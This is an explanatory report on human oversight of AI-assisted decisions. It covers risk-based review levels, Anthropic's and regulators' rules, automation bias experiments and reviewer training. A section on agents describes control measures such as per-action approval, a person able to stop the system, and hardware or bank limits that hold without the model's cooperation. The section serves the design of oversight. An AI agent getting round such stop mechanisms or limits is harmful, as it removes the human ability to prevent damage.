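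Anthropic treats favourable decisions differently from unfavourable ones. Where the law permits, nobody has to review a decision to pay an insurance claim, approve coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, grant access to a healthcare service, or grant or continue a public benefit. The decision must be wholly favourable, so a reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not qualify.

Anthropic gives no reason for this exemption, but a good one is that a mistaken payment costs the insurer or the public money, while a delay for review hurts the person waiting. The exemption does not cover loans, tenancies, jobs or university places. A loan can harm a borrower who cannot repay it, and a job or university place given to one applicant is no longer available to another.

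Anthropic's general terms prohibit using its models to make or suggest decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice, such as whether to investigate, arrest, prosecute or sentence someone, even if a human reviews the output. They also prohibit facial recognition. Police forces and courts may still use the models for legal research, and Anthropic may agree different restrictions with some government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate.

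The policy does not explain this prohibition either. Severity alone cannot account for it, since asylum decisions can be just as grave and Anthropic allows AI use in them with qualified review. The prohibition is listed with those on surveillance and censorship, which suggests that Anthropic is partly concerned about the use of state power as well as errors. Having a reviewer correct errors would not remove the concern about state power.

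Anthropic monitors use of its models and can suspend customers who break the rules. But it would struggle to tell whether a recruiter considered a recommendation carefully or copied it into another program. In practice, the quality of the review depends largely on the customer.

### What should move the level of review

These schemes use overlapping criteria, and six variables cover most of what matters. The table applies them to three uses.

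| Variable | Drafting a routine letter | Refusing a benefit | Stopping a person in the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of an error | Usually confusion or embarrassment | Possible loss of money for rent or food | Public questioning, possibly arrest |
| Reversibility | Easy to correct before sending | Back payment restores the money, but not a lost home | An apology does not undo the stop |
| Volume | Often high | Often high | Usually a few alerts in a session |
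| Speed | Can wait | Can usually wait for a proper check | Seconds |
| Autonomy | A person sends the letter | The system may recommend or decide | An officer decides whether to stop the person |
| Visibility of an error | High for someone who knows the case | Low if the applicant doesn't know how the system reached the result | Often low for the officer until the person proves who they are |

For the letter, it is enough that the sender reads it, with occasional checks on a sample. The sample checks matter because a wrong deadline in a template may be a small error in one letter but a large one in ten thousand. The letter's content also matters more than its format. Canada's scope guide treats drafting documents as outside the directive if the drafting does not affect anyone's rights, but a letter in which the AI system works out whether someone is entitled to a benefit is part of a benefit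 decision.

Refusing someone a benefit justifies much more oversight. The harm can be serious and the applicant may not know enough to challenge the refusal, while an officer normally has time to review the evidence. It is therefore reasonable for a qualified person to examine every proposed refusal before it takes effect and for auditors to check only a sample of approvals. Canada's 2023 directive would not always require this, because a system at level II may refuse a benefit on its own. At the higher levels, the directive requires departments to explain each refusal to the applicant.

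When police use facial recognition in the street, a match needs a careful check because an error can do serious harm, but officers have little time to make one. The organisation can partly make up for this beforehand, for example by removing outdated entries from the watchlist, setting a higher match threshold and testing officers on difficult pairs of faces. Where the EU's two-person rule applies, it adds a second check at the moment of decision. Officers can also start by asking the person a question instead of making an arrest, which makes an error easier to correct. If these measures don't make the check reliable enough, the proportionate choice is not to use the system there.

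Three variables concern the harm and how easily someone can detect it, while volume, speed and autonomy largely determine what kind of review is feasible. An organisation that mixes the two groups may wrongly conclude, for instance, that a decision needs little review because there are too many cases to review properly. A wrong refusal is no less harmful when there are many cases, so high volume is a reason to change the review method or hire more reviewers.

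### Agents that take many actions an hour

AI agents carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, sending messages and making payments. This makes it harder to organise approval before each action. If an agent takes 120 actions an hour, a person approving them all has thirty seconds for each and no time for other work.

One solution is to apply the same variables to each kind of action instead of to the agent as a whole. Searching a folder is usually harmless, so the agent can do it alone. Deleting records, sending a message outside the organisation or paying a bill is harder to reverse, so it can wait for a person's approval. That person then sees perhaps five requests an hour and has a reason to read each one.

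For the remaining actions, a person can monitor the agent and stop it, but this works only if the person notices a problem before it causes damage. Anthropic's rules for physical equipment address this. If Claude controls a machine that could injure someone and no person approves its commands, a qualified person must be able to observe the machine and stop it at any time. The machine must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection. The equipment, or a controller that does not depend on the model's output, must enforce limits on speed, force or temperature.

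These additional requirements do not apply if a qualified person reviews the commands before the machine executes them. More autonomy therefore brings stricter technical limits and changes the human's role. The same idea would work for software. A company could let an agent order supplies but have its bank block any payment above £500, so the limit holds even if the agent makes a mistake and nobody is watching.

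Anthropic does not require qualified review for software agents in general. An agent that ranks job applicants needs it because employment is a high-risk area, but an agent that buys supplies or reorganises a company's files does not. The people who build or deploy such agents are responsible for ensuring that the agents' actions comply with Anthropic's policy.

Checking actions one at a time can also miss an error that builds up over several steps. Suppose an agent collects an applicant's records, calculates their income and drafts a refusal. If the income figure is wrong, the letter may still be clear and consistent, and an officer who reads only the letter is unlikely to notice the error. It would be better for the officer to step in at the income calculation and compare the figure with the records.

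The Commission's draft guidelines treat agents as one system when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, which supports looking at the whole sequence of actions. In Canada, *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that the directive may extend to an agent that delegates tasks or carries out transactions. Neither approach settles how many points for human intervention are enough.

### Who chooses the level

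Scaling oversight to risk gives organisations discretion over how much review to do, and they have a financial reason to do too little. Careful review takes paid staff time, so a company saves money if it can describe a use as low-risk or a tool as only supporting a human decision.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, found that most employers regarded their automated recruitment tools as decision support, mainly because they believed people were meaningfully involved. But the evidence the regulator saw indicated that the tools were making decisions in practice. The employers may have sincerely believed that recruiters considered each recommendation because they knew recruiters could reject it.

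Canada's questionnaire has a similar weakness, because departments assess their own systems. Under the instructions, a department that does not know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but for questions about risk it means that a department that has investigated less may receive a lower impact level.

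Giving every output the same review would remove this discretion, but it would waste attention on the outputs that need it least. If an office handled 950 routine letters and 50 benefit refusals a week, and staff spent equal time on each, 95% of their effort would go into the letters. By halving the time per letter, they could spend more than ten times as long on each refusal. A uniform rule might also make review worse overall, because people who spend most of the day approving harmless documents may pay less attention when a harmful one arrives.

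This is a convincing case for varying the amount of review, but not for letting the organisation that pays for the review choose the amount unsupervised. Canada checks that choice by requiring departments to repeat the assessment before a system goes into production, publish the final results and be ready to supply evidence for their answers. From level II upwards, the 2023 directive also requires outside experts to review the system.

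The scale is weakest at level I, where the 2023 version requires neither expert review nor special approval. A department that wrongly places a risky system there avoids review by the people most likely to notice the mistake. Publishing the assessment helps only if someone reads it and knows enough to question it. Independent checks on a random sample of low-rated systems would address this problem, and would take far less work than reviewing every system as if it were high-risk.

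## Automation bias: why people follow wrong advice from a machine

A reviewer makes a system safer only by disagreeing with it when it is wrong. Automation bias makes reviewers less likely to do so, however much review an organisation pays for.

The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error means acting on wrong advice, as the police did when they stopped Shaun Thompson after a false match. An omission error means failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. Suppose an officer knows a wanted man's face from a briefing, and the man walks past the cameras without triggering an alert. The officer makes an omission error if they would have recognised him on an ordinary patrol but missed him because they were waiting for the software.

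The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick produced both kinds of error in an experiment reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Participants monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with help from a computer that was very reliable but not perfect. Those without the computer did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that the computer failed to announce, and followed its recommendations even when gauges that were always accurate contradicted them.

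In 2012, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt published a systematic review of 74 studies, with a focus on healthcare. When they pooled the few comparable results, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by a relative 26%. For example, if clinicians working alone got 20% of cases wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), the review also found that the effect depends on how the system presents its advice and how much effort the user puts into verifying it.

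### How the bias works

Reviewers usually see the machine's output before they have formed an opinion, so it can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. An officer who sees two faces under the word "match" may look for similarities and find them. Language models can strengthen this effect because their fluent explanations make the advice more credible, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out.

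Checking also takes more effort than accepting. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. Half the workers had to type in the right number whenever they rejected a figure. These workers accepted slightly more of the wrong figures than the others did, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer.

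Sterz and colleagues point out that people pay even less attention when a system has been reliable in the past. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied (quoted in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, recruiters with a better AI system read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one (described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026).

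Reliability probably takes a while to have this effect. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and this made no difference to how people handled the next seven, perhaps because three were too few to build or destroy trust. People's existing attitudes mattered more. Workers who liked AI missed more errors than those who were sceptical of it.

Finally, reviewers may feel that they share responsibility with the supplier, the manager who bought the system, or the software itself. The evidence for this is thinner. The trial record *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning* lists diffusion of responsibility among the mechanisms that may make doctors accept AI advice uncritically, but presents this as an assumption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) offers some indirect support, saying that the strength of automation bias appears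 to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

### How to measure it

To measure automation bias, researchers take the rate of wrong decisions people make when the machine's advice is wrong and subtract the rate of wrong decisions on the same cases when people have no machine. The cases must be the same because those a machine gets wrong, such as blurred photographs, are often hard for people too.

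Imagine two benefits offices that use the same software for 1,000 applications each. In each office, the software gives a wrong recommendation on 50 applications, and staff reject 40 recommendations.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations accepted | 960 of 1,000 (96%) | 960 of 1,000 (96%) |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 0 of 950 | 35 of 950 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 50 (20%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
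| Wrong decisions on the same 50 cases without the software | 8 of 50 (16%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Automation bias | 4 percentage points | 74 percentage points |

The identical agreement rates hide the difference between the two offices. Office B accepted 45 of the 50 wrong recommendations (90%), but even that does not prove automation bias. If the 50 applicants had sent in convincing forgeries, staff without the software might have got 42 of the cases wrong. The software would then have added only three errors, or 6 percentage points.

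In a laboratory experiment reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 359 people answered seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. Of these people, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Many would presumably have given the same tempting answer without it, since people who worked alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. With the faulty chatbot available, the error rate was 68.5%, so the automation bias was 14.3 percentage points. That is an average over all the puzzles for which the chatbot was wrong, and people consulted it on only 52.8% of them. Assuming the chatbot had no effect when people did not open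 it, the bias when they did was about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

The chatbot also helped people when it was right, raising the share of correct answers from 45.8% to 71.0%, a gain of 25.2 points. The overall effect therefore depends on how often it is wrong. If *e* is the share of puzzles on which it is wrong, the change in the error rate is

14.3*e* − 25.2(1 − *e*) percentage points,

which is zero when *e* is about 0.64. On these figures, a chatbot would reduce the total number of mistakes unless it was wrong on nearly two thirds of the puzzles. This assumes that people would follow it just as readily however often it was wrong, which is doubtful at such a high error rate. But it explains how a system can cause automation bias and still be worth using. The danger for oversight is that the remaining mistakes are the ones the reviewer is least likely to catch.

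People may also not notice that they need help. Those with access to the chatbot were 77.0% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65.3% for those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in an experiment with 863 participants that AI advice reduced the share of "I don't know" answers by about 30 percentage points. It also reduced accuracy, by 17 points when nothing depended on the answer and by 11 when participants had a stake in being right. A reviewer who is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to ask a colleague for help.

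### Experiments with medical staff

The measured effect in medicine ranges from small to very large, partly because the experiments make different comparisons. An experiment can get a fair baseline by asking for a judgement before showing the advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography*, participants interpreted medical images, saw feedback from an AI system and could then change their minds. Their accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was wrong and rose by 13.4 points when it was right. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

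*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used the same approach with pathology experts, who estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement 38 times (about 7%), and correct advice led them to fix a wrong one 29 times. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher. Time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

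Both experiments may understate the problem in ordinary work, where people usually see the machine's advice before they have settled on their own answer. Someone who has already committed to an answer can compare it with the machine's.

Other trials report larger effects but lack an unaided group. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

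That figure combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. If physicians working alone would have scored 75%, most of the gap came from the help that right advice gave. If they would have scored 84% alone, nearly all of it came from the harm that wrong advice did. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations. It does show that physicians who can ignore an AI system's advice, and have learned to evaluate it critically, still do worse when the advice is worse.

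The same caution applies to an often-cited 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The benefit of correct suggestions can hardly explain such a large gap among specialists, so much of it was probably automation bias, but we can't tell how much because the experiment included no unaided readings.

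Experience reduced the effect in several of these studies. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, wrong advice misled medical students most, and its effect declined with years of clinical work. Experienced clinicians can more easily recognize a wrong answer, which may protect them better than a general suspicion of machines. Similarly, the online workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of mistyped numbers but only 31% of the errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot.

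### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Kahn and colleagues looked for both failures among 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When AI advice was wrong and participants had enough information to see this, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, and the public did so 18.2% of the time. The groups differed in ways other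 than military training, including how well they did in the practice rounds.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because it counts everyone who did not change their answer after correct advice, which seems to include people who were already right. Members of the public each had five easy rounds and received AI advice in about four ninths of them, or roughly 1,560 rounds in total. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds, so it cannot be limited to those in which the participant and the AI disagreed.

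A 2024 experiment by Ethan Goh and colleagues, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, provides clearer evidence. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access gained almost nothing from it, either because they dismissed its answers or because they didn't know how to get good ones.

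### Following advice selectively

Reviewers may also accept advice when it suits them. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In the second, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a social group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers call this selective adherence.

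A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, selective adherence is not inevitable.

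None of the three experiments found that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. This does not contradict the evidence for automation bias, because the experiments compared two sources of advice rather than advice with no advice. People may be too willing to follow both algorithms and experts.

Selective adherence is a particular problem for oversight because it can make a fair system's results unfair. Suppose software recommends fraud investigations equally often for two ethnic groups, but officials confirm 90% of the recommendations for one group and 60% for the other. The discrimination then comes from the officials who review each decision.

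*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI support. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but participants' own biases still affected those decisions. In interviews, participants prioritized their company's interests over fairness. Using a fairer system reduced discrimination more in this experiment than having professionals review an unfair one.

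### When people and AI do worse together

Overreliance and distrust can both make a reviewer's decisions worse than the machine's. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

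The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both of them (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments in the analysis shows both patterns with the same design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
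| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. People who can barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one have little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject, so many of their corrections replace a right answer with a wrong one. Showing them the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

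These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall loss or gain in the studies from 2022–23 alone. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update of the analysis by the same team, still found a loss with newer systems. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 results) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, from 171 results).

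As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, this becomes a serious argument against requiring a human reviewer for every decision. If a program detects fraudulent claims better than the staff who check it, their overrides may lead to more wrong decisions. The argument is weaker where some errors matter far more than others. A reviewer who wrongly changes ten harmless classifications but prevents one wrongful arrest lowers average accuracy and may still be worth having. The results also vary widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office. An organisation needs to know whether its own reviewers improve its system's decisions, and which kinds of error they correct.

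### What laboratory tasks cannot show

Many of the participants in these experiments had little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their work. Other studies with experts and realistic tasks did find automation bias, but the evidence was much weaker than in studies with online workers. This suggests that experiments that pay non-experts a small fee to predict whether a criminal will reoffend exaggerate how much a professional would defer to a machine.

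The frequency of errors may distort the results in the opposite direction. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the radiologists received a wrong suggestion for 12 of 40 mammograms. Few organisations would keep a system that failed so often. A real reviewer may see hundreds of correct outputs before a wrong one and be much less attentive by then. An hour-long experiment can't reproduce months of uneventful work or pressure from a manager to clear the queue.

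Professionals can often check a machine's advice in ways that experiments usually do not allow. A doctor can examine the patient again, and a benefits officer can telephone the applicant. Professionals may also have to answer for a mistake, which could make them more careful, or make them follow the machine because that is easier to defend. An error rate measured in the laboratory therefore cannot simply be scaled up or down to predict the rate at work.

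Field studies avoid some of these problems. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where some specialists had help from a chatbot called PreA. Their clinical notes showed no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans from those of colleagues without it, and a program could distinguish the two sets of notes little better than chance. The specialists apparently did not just copy what the chatbot wrote. But if its content was mostly sound, they had few wrong recommendations to resist, and we cannot tell from the similar notes what they would have done with a bad one.

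## What training can and cannot do

Training is the obvious remedy for reviewers who follow wrong advice, and many policies on human oversight include it, but people use the word for three different things. AI literacy is general knowledge of how AI systems work and why they make mistakes. System instruction covers one product and its weaknesses, such as the lighting in which a facial recognition system raises more false alerts. In error practice, reviewers look for planted mistakes in a system's output and then learn which ones they missed. A police force could give its officers two days of AI literacy and no error practice, and its records would still show that every officer had received training.

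### What staff should learn

The ICO's *Task 5* gives guidance on preparing staff who use AI output to make decisions about people. Much of it concerns AI literacy. It recommends teaching staff the basics of machine learning, its limitations, and how to read signs of uncertainty such as error bars. It also recommends that staff learn about automation bias and unjustified distrust, and that trainers avoid describing AI systems as if they were human.

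The guidance also expects staff to understand how the input data relate to the result and to judge which of those relationships matter in each case. This requires training on the specific system. For example, software might mark a benefit claim as possible fraud because the claimant has moved house three times in a year. An officer who knows that the software counts changes of address, and that this claimant was escaping a violent partner, can see that the moves are no sign of fraud. Learning that AI can be biased would not, alone, give the officer any particular reason to doubt the result.

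Training on a specific system should also cover how often the system fails in local use, under what conditions, and which problems it cannot detect. The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of what can happen without such training. An automatic system sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly, and pilots hesitated or struggled to override it, partly because they were inadequately trained. This contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. A general lesson on automation bias would have done little to help a pilot recognise that fault and respond within seconds.

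The ICO's checklist covers what an organisation has trained its staff to do. It has no item for practice with errors or for a test of whether staff can apply what they have learned, so an organisation could satisfy the whole checklist by giving staff a good lecture.

### General knowledge of AI

A little knowledge of AI may even make people rely on it more. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task and scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the lowest scores had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI system. The chance was 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject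 overestimate how well they understand it.

If learning about AI causes this pattern, a short course could make complete beginners more likely to defer to a machine. The survey can't show that learning is the cause, because people who have learned about AI may differ from others in many ways. It also counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the highest scorers may have been better at spotting bad advice or just more stubborn. Few people knew much about AI, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both quiz questions correctly.

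The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, and they also knew more about AI. But when Kahn and colleagues controlled for which group people belonged to, their age, sex, attitudes to AI and practice scores, a person's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. Something else about the cadets, such as their military training or motivation, may have protected them.

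The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still undergoing testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Good instruction about a system should have this effect on reviewers. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so responding to it could not make the cadets more accurate.

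Better evidence comes from *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), an experiment that assigned people to training at random. In it, 36 Estonian school students received eight mathematical puzzles with answers from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. Beforehand, 19 of the students spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it. The other 17 read only a short general introduction.

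| | Short introduction | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Right decisions about whether to use the answer | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The small fall in the first row could easily be due to chance, while the rise in the second is statistically significant. The last row, calculated from the other two, suggests that the text made students more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment had only 36 students, so it could have missed a real benefit. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce reliance on wrong advice, though neither used a language model.

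Telling people to be sceptical has had similarly poor results. Paderborn University describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with the help of an AI system whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. A reviewer can't tell from a general warning which outputs to doubt.

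Longer courses may do better, but the trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan cannot show whether they do. The physicians' 20-hour course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Those whose advice contained planted errors still put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for those given error-free advice. About 70% of participants chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

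Because every physician in the trial had taken the course, the results cannot show whether it helped. To find out, researchers would need to add two groups of untrained physicians, one given error-free advice and one given flawed advice. They could then compare how much flawed advice lowered scores with and without training. If scores fell by 25 points among untrained physicians and 14 among trained ones, the course would have prevented 11 points of the damage.

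Asking staff whether they found a course useful cannot replace such a test. The students who read the longer text about ChatGPT felt better informed about how it works and how to use it, but they made no better use of its answers. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. A reviewer who feels confident after a course may therefore need testing as much as anyone else.

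### Practice at catching errors

The most encouraging results come from experiments in Berlin in which people supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke and proposed a diagnosis. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, but this took time away from their other tasks.

In the first of these experiments, Dietrich Manzey, Elin Bahner and Anke Hüper let some trainees encounter wrong diagnoses during training and only told the others that failures might occur. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) recounts that trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly. But they did not monitor the system more closely when the diagnostic aid was silent, as it would be if it missed a fault.

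Bahner and colleagues then studied missed alarms with 23 engineering students. During training, half experienced two faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others only received a warning. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) returned to wrong diagnoses with 88 students. Half received one wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session, and all received one at the end.

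| What some participants had experienced | Later error | Warning only | Warning and experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two missed alarms | Overlooking the first fault with no alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Two missed alarms | Following a wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |
| One wrong diagnosis | Following another wrong diagnosis | 20.4% | 4.5% |

Participants made far fewer errors of the kind they had practised on, but practice with missed alarms did not help them recognise a wrong diagnosis. Error practice therefore has to cover every important way the system can fail. This is a strong reason to combine it with system instruction, since an organisation must know how its system fails before it can plant realistic errors.

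People also learn from failures during real work. When the aid missed a second fault, only 22.2% of those who had only been warned overlooked it, close to the 18.2% in the trained group. They had learned from the first missed fault what the others had learned in training. In a real control room, that first missed fault could kill someone, which is the best reason to train people beforehand.

The size of the benefit at work is hard to predict. The groups that received only a warning followed a wrong diagnosis 20.4% of the time in one experiment and about 74% in the other, although the tasks were very similar. The participants were students, and the longest sessions lasted about two hours, so the experiments do not show whether the effect would last through months in which the system worked perfectly.

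Practice also seems unable to prevent every error. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, 11 people followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened all the readings they needed to prove it wrong. Four of the five seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. A log of their clicks would have shown a complete check, so it would be better for trainers to ask trainees what the readings mean than to check that they opened them.

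The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the Berlin results if "prevent" means "eliminate". A fall from 20.4% to 4.5% is still worthwhile, especially since a single wrong diagnosis was enough to produce it.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some checking habits can carry over to other tasks. The researchers held a two-hour workshop at a French school for pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how chatbots fail, then practised judging whether a prompt would produce a useful answer, evaluating the answer, and improving the prompt if necessary. Two days later they used a chatbot to solve science problems not covered in the workshop. Some of the suggested prompts left out important information.

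Pupils from the workshop accepted these poor prompts 51.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for pupils who had not attended. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got modestly better results. But the school's timetable determined which classes attended, and 27 pupils who attended missed the test, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The workshop also combined AI literacy with practice, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Still, the study suggests two hours with exercises can achieve more than four minutes of reading.

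### When the limit is aptitude

Training can teach a reviewer to look carefully at two faces, but the reviewer must also be able to tell them apart. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 49 passport officers in Sydney who averaged more than eight years in the job. Nearly all had taken a short course in comparing faces one feature at a time. In one test, students came to the officers' desks, and the officers had ten seconds to compare each student with a photograph. They accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. On a standard test with pairs of photographs, the officers scored 79.2%, no better than the 81.3% average for other people who had taken it.

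Length of service made no difference to accuracy in any of the tests, probably because officers rarely find out whether they were right. An officer who accepts an impostor's photograph usually hears nothing more about it and can repeat the mistake for years. White and colleagues note that training with feedback on each answer has shown some promise, although the improvements were modest.

These tests measured how well officers compare faces without a machine, but the results were just as discouraging for officers who work with one. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports that passport officers who checked an average of 60 lists of possible matches a day did no better than untrained students at choosing from such lists.

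In medicine, experience gives some protection against wrong advice, but reviewers may need a lot of it. In the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, moderately experienced radiologists were right only 24.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, much closer to the inexperienced group than to the very experienced one. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, the odds of automation bias at the higher level of training were about a tenth of those at the lower level, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate. Both results concern training in radiology, not in AI. They suggest that an organisation short of competent reviewers may do better to hire people who know the subject than to send its existing staff on an AI course.

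Radiologists may gain more from experience than passport officers do because a biopsy or a later scan can show them that they were wrong. None of these studies tested that explanation, but it is a reason for employers to ask, before relying on experience, how reviewers in that job find out about their mistakes.

If reviewers differ greatly in aptitude and training changes this little, employers should select reviewers for aptitude as well as train them. Some passport officers got every answer right, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing would give 50%. These differences tend to persist when people retake the same test, so White and colleagues argue that selecting for aptitude would bring an immediate and sizeable improvement.

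The selection test should closely resemble the job. How well someone remembers faces only weakly predicts how well they compare two unfamiliar ones, so a detective known for recognising suspects may still be a poor choice. Employers should retest the highest scorers with new pictures, because some of them will have been lucky. Someone who compares faces well may still defer to the software, so part of the test should show candidates some of the software's wrong answers.

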